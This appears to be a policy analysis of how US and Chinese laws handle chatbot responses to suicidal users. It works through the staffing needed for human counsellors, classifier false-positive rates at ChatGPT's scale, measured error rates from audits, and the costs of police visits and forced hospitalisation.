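In December 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging them to add safeguards (MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025)). By May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described attorneys general as moving from inquiries to enforcement. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, which fits that description.

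The older laws have an advantage here because a state can show that a company misled consumers by comparing the company's public statements with its product. SB 243 helps indirectly, since a published protocol is another statement to check. If Inflection promises that Pi will direct people to a helpline and testers find that it often doesn't, an attorney general has a specific discrepancy to cite. This also gives companies a reason to keep their protocols vague.

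### Whether a duty to publish and refer leads to better care

A legal minimum is worth having because a compulsory referral would improve on the policies that DeepSeek and xAI had in February 2026. Requiring companies to publish their procedures also lets researchers compare them, and may make a company realize that it has no procedure.

The laws give companies much less reason to go beyond referrals. A company could give a user every referral that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, report them all to California and meet the referral duty, even if the rest of the conversation went badly wrong. SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing harmful content, which is more relevant to what his parents allege, but it sets no standard for how well the protocol must work.

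The annual count could even encourage the wrong kind of effort, because a company might prefer a low number to avoid bad headlines or a high one to protect itself from lawsuits. The count is also hard to interpret. If one chatbot issues two million referrals in a year and another issues one million, the first may be better at noticing distress, have more users, or show a crisis banner to many people who are not in distress. Nobody can tell which without the number of users and some measure of missed cases.

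Many companies will probably do only the minimum that the present American laws require. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do more than refer users to a helpline, and OpenAI began much of that work before these laws took effect. Oregon's approach is better because it addresses what happens after a helpline referral has failed, when the user most needs something else, but it still depends on someone checking that companies comply. Adam's Law brings back independent audits for products that children use, but the audit reports will be confidential, and the public will see only an annual report from California's attorney general, starting in 2028. California could learn far more from SB 243 if it also required companies to report results from a standard set of test conversations, including how often the referral failed to appear.

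The industry objects to the cost. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of Adam's Law overly prescriptive, and a startup group said it would burden small companies disproportionately. The objection is reasonable for yearly audits but weak for publishing test results, since automated tests are cheap to run and a company that has never tested its chatbot with suicidal users shouldn't be offering it to them.

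### Whether humans could take over the conversations

The final Chinese rules don't explain why the regulators dropped the requirement that a human take over the conversation, but the reason may have been that too many conversations would need one. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, roughly ten times the average weekly number of calls, texts and chats to the 988 Lifeline.

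If each of those users talked to a trained person for half an hour, OpenAI would need 600,000 hours of conversation a week. Paid Lifeline counsellors averaged 28.5 hours a week on calls. At that rate, the company would need about 21,000 counsellors, even with no gaps between conversations, and they would have to cover dozens of languages. OpenAI could probably afford them, but it would struggle to recruit and train that many people without taking them from crisis lines.

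The Chinese draft had a narrower trigger: the user had to state explicitly that they would carry out suicide or self-harm. If one in 20 of the 1.2 million did so, OpenAI would need about 1,050 counsellors by the same calculation. That is a large department, but not an unreasonable one for a company of its size.

Small companies would have a different problem. A company with 50,000 weekly users and the same rate of suicidal planning would see about 75 people in crisis a week, who would need fewer than 40 hours of conversation in total. But these users could write at any hour, and keeping one counsellor on duty around the clock takes six people. The counsellors would spend most of their time waiting, and the one on duty still couldn't handle two users in crisis at once. Several companies could share a service, or pay existing crisis lines to take the conversations.

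Takeover also has a drawback for the user. Someone may have told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts because no person was listening, and the draft didn't require the company to ask before a stranger stepped in. It would be better to ask first, "A trained counsellor can join this chat now. Would you like that?" Those who accept would get something close to a warm handoff, without having to explain everything again. Many would decline, so fewer counsellors would be needed.

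A law could require this offer only for the most explicit cases, set a maximum waiting time, and require a direct connection to a crisis line if nobody at the company is free. The helpline option in Adam's Law comes close, although the child still has to start again with someone who hasn't seen the chat. California could fix that by requiring companies to let the child read a short summary and then send it to the counsellor.

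## What false alarms cost, worked through with ChatGPT's user numbers

Hiring 21,000 counsellors for ChatGPT's suicidal users would help only if OpenAI could identify those users. The company has to rely on a classifier to flag them, and we can roughly estimate from ChatGPT's user numbers how many of the flags would be wrong.

### From 1.2 billion users to 14 million flags

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both of these and on the base rate:

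positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that 0.15 percent of them (OpenAI's estimate from October 2025) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a classifier has 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. All four inputs are uncertain, and the two accuracy figures are pure assumptions.

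On these numbers, 1.8 million users are at risk. The classifier correctly flags 1.71 million of them and misses 90,000. It also flags 1 percent of the other 1,198 million users, producing 12 million false positives, so only one flag in eight is correct. At 99.9 percent specificity, false positives fall to 1.2 million and nearly three flags in five are correct. Perfect sensitivity would help much less, raising the share of correct flags only from 12.5 to 13.1 percent at 99 percent specificity.

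If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and reads for 35 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 33,000 full-time reviewers in the first case and 6,900 in the second. If OpenAI reviewed flags only for users who had named a trusted contact, it would need about 330 reviewers in the first case, assuming that one user in a hundred had named one and that the classifier flagged those users as often as everyone else.

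The calculation assumes one test per user per week, but a classifier that checks every message has many more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, each user sends 50 messages a week, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 5 percent of the users who are not at risk, or 58 million people. In practice it will flag fewer people because the mistakes will cluster. Someone writing a crime novel may trigger it every evening, while most people never do. A company that reports 99.9 percent specificity should still explain whether it means messages, conversations or users.

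### Error rates that researchers have measured

The best measurements from real conversations come from Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data.

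Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The researchers' language-model judge flagged 11 conversations, including all six. Its sensitivity was 100 percent, although with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 54 percent. Its specificity was 99.2 percent.

These rates are similar to the assumed ones, which made one flag in eight correct. More than half of the judge's flags were correct because 1 percent of the Ash conversations contained a real case, about seven times ChatGPT's base rate. At ChatGPT's base rate of 0.15 percent, about 15 percent of the flags would be correct with the same accuracy. Given the uncertainty in the specificity, that share could be anywhere from 7 to 33 percent.

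The classifier that runs while people use Ash did less well than the judge, which was a tool for the audit. It caught 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, and clinicians confirmed that 80 of those it missed were real cases. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier's sensitivity within this group would be 85 percent. But in 77 of the 80 conversations, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury, not suicide.

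The audit also shows how staffing can determine a threshold. The judge assessed each conversation four times. In September, a single flag sent a conversation to clinicians if the live classifier hadn't caught it, and 231 of the 276 they read contained nothing relevant. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the volume, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four. The share of reviews that found a real case rose from 16 to 51 percent. The change seems to have done little harm, because among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, clinicians found none in which a user had needed crisis resources and not received them.

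A crisis filter's accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar messages. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from Verily, the health technology company where nearly all of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages created by Verily, the filter's sensitivity was 99.0 percent and its specificity 99.2 percent. On 794 messages from another dataset, sensitivity barely changed but specificity fell to 85.9 percent. At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag 169 million ChatGPT users a week.

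The researchers also tested a moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers, which may differ from the classifiers in ChatGPT itself. On Verily's messages it had a specificity of 99.9 percent but caught only 41.9 percent of crises, partly because it doesn't cover some of Verily's categories, such as neglect. The table applies these rates to 1.2 billion users and a base rate of 0.15 percent.

| Source of the rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False positives | Share correct |
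|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 95% | 99% | 1.7 million | 12 million | 12% |
| Assumption | 95% | 99.9% | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 59% |
| Audit judge (Stamatis and colleagues) | 100% | 99.2% | 1.8 million | 10 million | 15% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, Verily's messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 41.9% | 99.9% | 0.75 million | 1.2 million | 39% |
| Verily's filter, other messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.8 million | 169 million | 1% |

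The last row is probably too pessimistic for ChatGPT. Many messages there are about code, recipes or homework, which few classifiers would mistake for a suicide plan, so specificity across all users could be well above 99.9 percent. Most false alarms would then involve people who write about suicide for other reasons, such as nurses, novelists and the recently bereaved.

The sensitivity figures, on the other hand, may be too high. About 91 percent of Verily's crisis messages expressed the risk outright, and all of them were single messages with no surrounding conversation. *Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, tested five models on more than 2,000 messages from public datasets and found that every model handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

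### Finding the people in immediate danger

Someone who shows signs of suicidal planning or intent may still be far from attempting suicide. Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), written by a therapist, explains that even a plan alone does not count as imminent risk, the standard for forced hospital care in many American states. A company that wants to send help therefore needs a second, stricter test.

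Suppose reviewers have removed every false positive and the second test covers all 1.8 million users at risk. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of them, or 1,800 people, is in immediate danger. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would find 1,620 of those people and wrongly flag 18,000 others, so about one flag in twelve would be correct.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 in 100 were in immediate danger, nearly half the flags would be correct. But if the company skipped the reviewers and ran the second test on all 13.7 million flags from the first, with the same error rates, only about 1 in 90 would be correct.

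The assumed accuracy is also much better than anything researchers have achieved in predicting suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. For suicide, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, so they rated more than half of the people who later died as low risk. They did no better than the older questionnaires. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes the same problem in a 1983 study, where 96.3 percent of the high-risk predictions were false positives.

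With the pooled rates, the second test would find 810 of the 1,800 people in immediate danger and wrongly flag 90,000 others, so one flag in 112 would be correct. The comparison is imperfect because those algorithms mostly used medical and administrative records to predict deaths over months or years, whereas a chatbot company can see what someone is writing as they write it. A user's statement that they have begun an attempt is much stronger evidence of immediate danger than a diagnosis made months earlier.

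Looking only a few days ahead doesn't solve the problem by itself, because fewer people die in a shorter period. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* describes a model that ranked recently discharged patients by risk. The 5 percent with the highest scores included 41 percent of those who died by suicide within a week, but only about one in 530 people in that group died that week.

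Chatbots are not much better at separating emergencies from cases that are urgent but not emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 5.5 percent of the emergencies too low, always as needing assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They rated 47.6 percent of the cases that did belong at that level as emergencies. That is far above the 1 percent false alarm rate implied by the 99 percent specificity assumed above, though most of the 1.8 million users would be easier to rule out than these near-emergencies.

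Of the chatbots' 786 mistakes, 763 were ratings that were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate more of the other cases. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order but used different thresholds between urgency levels. Developers can adjust those thresholds more easily than they can teach a model to recognise a crisis. However, a company could not safely limit human review to cases where the chatbot was unsure, because the chatbots reported high confidence in their ratings of every emergency they missed. The chatbots also received a complete account of each case in one long message, which few people in crisis would write.

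### What a wrong flag can do to someone

If one flag in twelve is correct, the other eleven people get a response they don't need. A banner takes a few seconds of their time, but if the response is a police visit, officers come to the doors of about 18,000 of these people a week because of something they typed. For comparison, OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, all under its much narrower policy.

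A needless banner can still do some harm. It irritates people, and those who have dismissed it ten times may not read it when they need it. People may also learn to avoid certain subjects. The therapist at Speaking of Suicide argues that clients need to be able to talk about suicidal thoughts without the therapist "freaking out". This is one clinician's opinion about therapy, but someone who gets a helpline number whenever they mention being tired of life could easily stop mentioning it.

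No one knows how often banners or alerts to relatives keep people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. The possible loss is large because anyone who might disclose such thoughts could be deterred, not only those the software flags. If the prospect of a police visit kept one in ten of the 1.8 million users from saying anything, 180,000 people a week would miss out on a supportive reply and a helpline number, while the visits would be aimed at only 1,800.

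A mistaken alert to a relative can do more lasting harm. A teenager who asked for help with a short story about suicide might have to persuade her mother that it was homework. Some parents would start reading their child's messages. Her mother might also take the next alert less seriously, even if it was correct.

American police sometimes kill the people they are called to help. A Washington Post review of its database of police shootings found 178 such cases between 2019 and 2021. Nobody keeps a national count of welfare checks, so we can't calculate the risk per visit, and an average would understate the risk to some minority groups.

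A visit can also end in a forced hospital stay, and many people die by suicide after one. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed 72,275 people whom Swedish hospitals had treated against their will. Their suicide rate was highest in the first month after discharge, at about four times the five-year average. Over five years, it was 1.57 times the rate among psychiatric inpatients as a whole.

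This does not show that forced care caused the deaths, because hospitals detain the people who are most ill. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* argues that admission itself may add to the risk, but it concedes that this selection probably explains a large part of the pattern and that no controlled studies exist.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, comes closer to separating the two. It compares patients in the Pittsburgh area who were evaluated by different emergency doctors. Patients saw whichever doctor was free, and some doctors hospitalised 64 percent of the people they evaluated while others hospitalised 93 percent. About 43 percent of patients were judgement calls, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not. For these patients, a forced stay raised the risk of death by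 suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1 percent. Their earnings also fell, and more of them entered homeless shelters.

The finding covers one county and doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would have admitted. deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that patients were assigned to doctors at random and that doctors affected patients' outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. The second doubt seems harder to dismiss, because a doctor who rarely detains people may also be better at calming them or arranging other care. Even so, the study handles selection bias far better than comparing detained patients with everyone else would.

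Hospital care seems to help some people. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a review, describes a study of American veterans in which patients who had attempted suicide within the past day made fewer attempts over the following year if they were hospitalised. Hospitalisation made no such difference for those who had only thought about suicide or whose attempt was two to seven days old. The people most likely to benefit are therefore also those whose danger is easiest to recognise from what they write.

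### How the threshold follows from the costs

Companies have to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missing people. At 95 percent sensitivity, the first classifier misses 90,000 users a week. If the 1 in 1,000 guess is right, about 90 of them are in immediate danger, and some may die. But missing a user does harm only to the extent that the measure would have helped, and the user may get help anyway, as did most of those Ash's classifier missed.

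If a measure does B good when the flag is correct and C harm when it is wrong, the company should act when the chance that the flag is correct exceeds C ÷ (B + C). For example, if one useful banner does as much good as 1,000 needless ones do harm, the app should show the banner whenever that chance is above about 0.1 percent. A classifier whose flags are correct one time in eight easily meets this standard.

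Insel notes in *Chatbot Safety* that little data suggests hotline pop-ups work, so the ratio of 1,000 to 1 may sound generous. Suppose that only one correctly shown banner in 100 leads somebody to get help. With seven false positives for each correct flag, the app would show 700 needless banners for each person helped. At three seconds each, they would take up 35 minutes of other people's time. Helping one person would still be worth that time, unless the banners also make people stop talking.

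A flag must be much more accurate to justify sending police. Suppose, as a guess, that one needless visit in ten ends in a forced hospital stay and that officers kill one person in every 100,000 visits. Suppose also that each stay raises the risk of death by 1.0 percentage point, the increase found near Pittsburgh. These figures imply about one death per 1,000 needless visits, nearly all of them after a hospital stay. The required accuracy also depends on how often a visit to someone in immediate danger saves a life, which nobody has measured.

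| Visits to people in immediate danger that save a life | Share of flags that must be correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The assumed second test, with 8 percent of its flags correct, would justify visits only if they saved more than about one in 90 of the people in danger. A test as accurate as the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, with 0.9 percent of flags correct, would not quite justify visits even under the table's most optimistic assumption. The table also counts only deaths. Counting injury, fear and lost disclosure would raise the share of people that visits would need to save, and so would allowing for those whom a counsellor or a friend might have saved without the police. A user who writes that an attempt is under way remains the exception, because there is little doubt about the danger.

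Spittal and colleagues conclude that such predictions are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would instead assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* is more favourable to prediction and cites an economic analysis of American primary care. At 95 percent specificity, safety planning with follow-up calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8 percent of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7 percent.

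Much of this dispute is about what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a cheap and helpful phone call, it is acceptable that few flags are correct, but this becomes a serious problem if people who aren't flagged get nothing. A chatbot company can largely avoid that problem by giving every user a careful reply and using the classifier only to decide what else to do.

The rule applies to each flag, not to the average. If one flag in eight is correct overall, some will be near certain and others hardly more likely than chance. Lowering the threshold adds mostly weak flags, so a company should check how often the flags just above the threshold are correct. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health systems choosing thresholds partly by how many patients their staff can help, as the Ash researchers did when their clinicians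 fell behind. A company that hires more reviewers can therefore lower its threshold and miss fewer people.

A chatbot can also make a flag more accurate by asking the user a direct question. Suppose it asks all 13.7 million flagged users whether they are thinking about killing themselves, and 80 percent of those at risk and 5 percent of the others say yes. About 70 percent of the people who say yes would be at risk, compared with 12 percent of all flagged users, so a reviewer could start with those who said yes. But 342,000 people at risk would say no. Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when a clinician asks. A denial might therefore justify not alerting a relative, but the app should still show the helpline.
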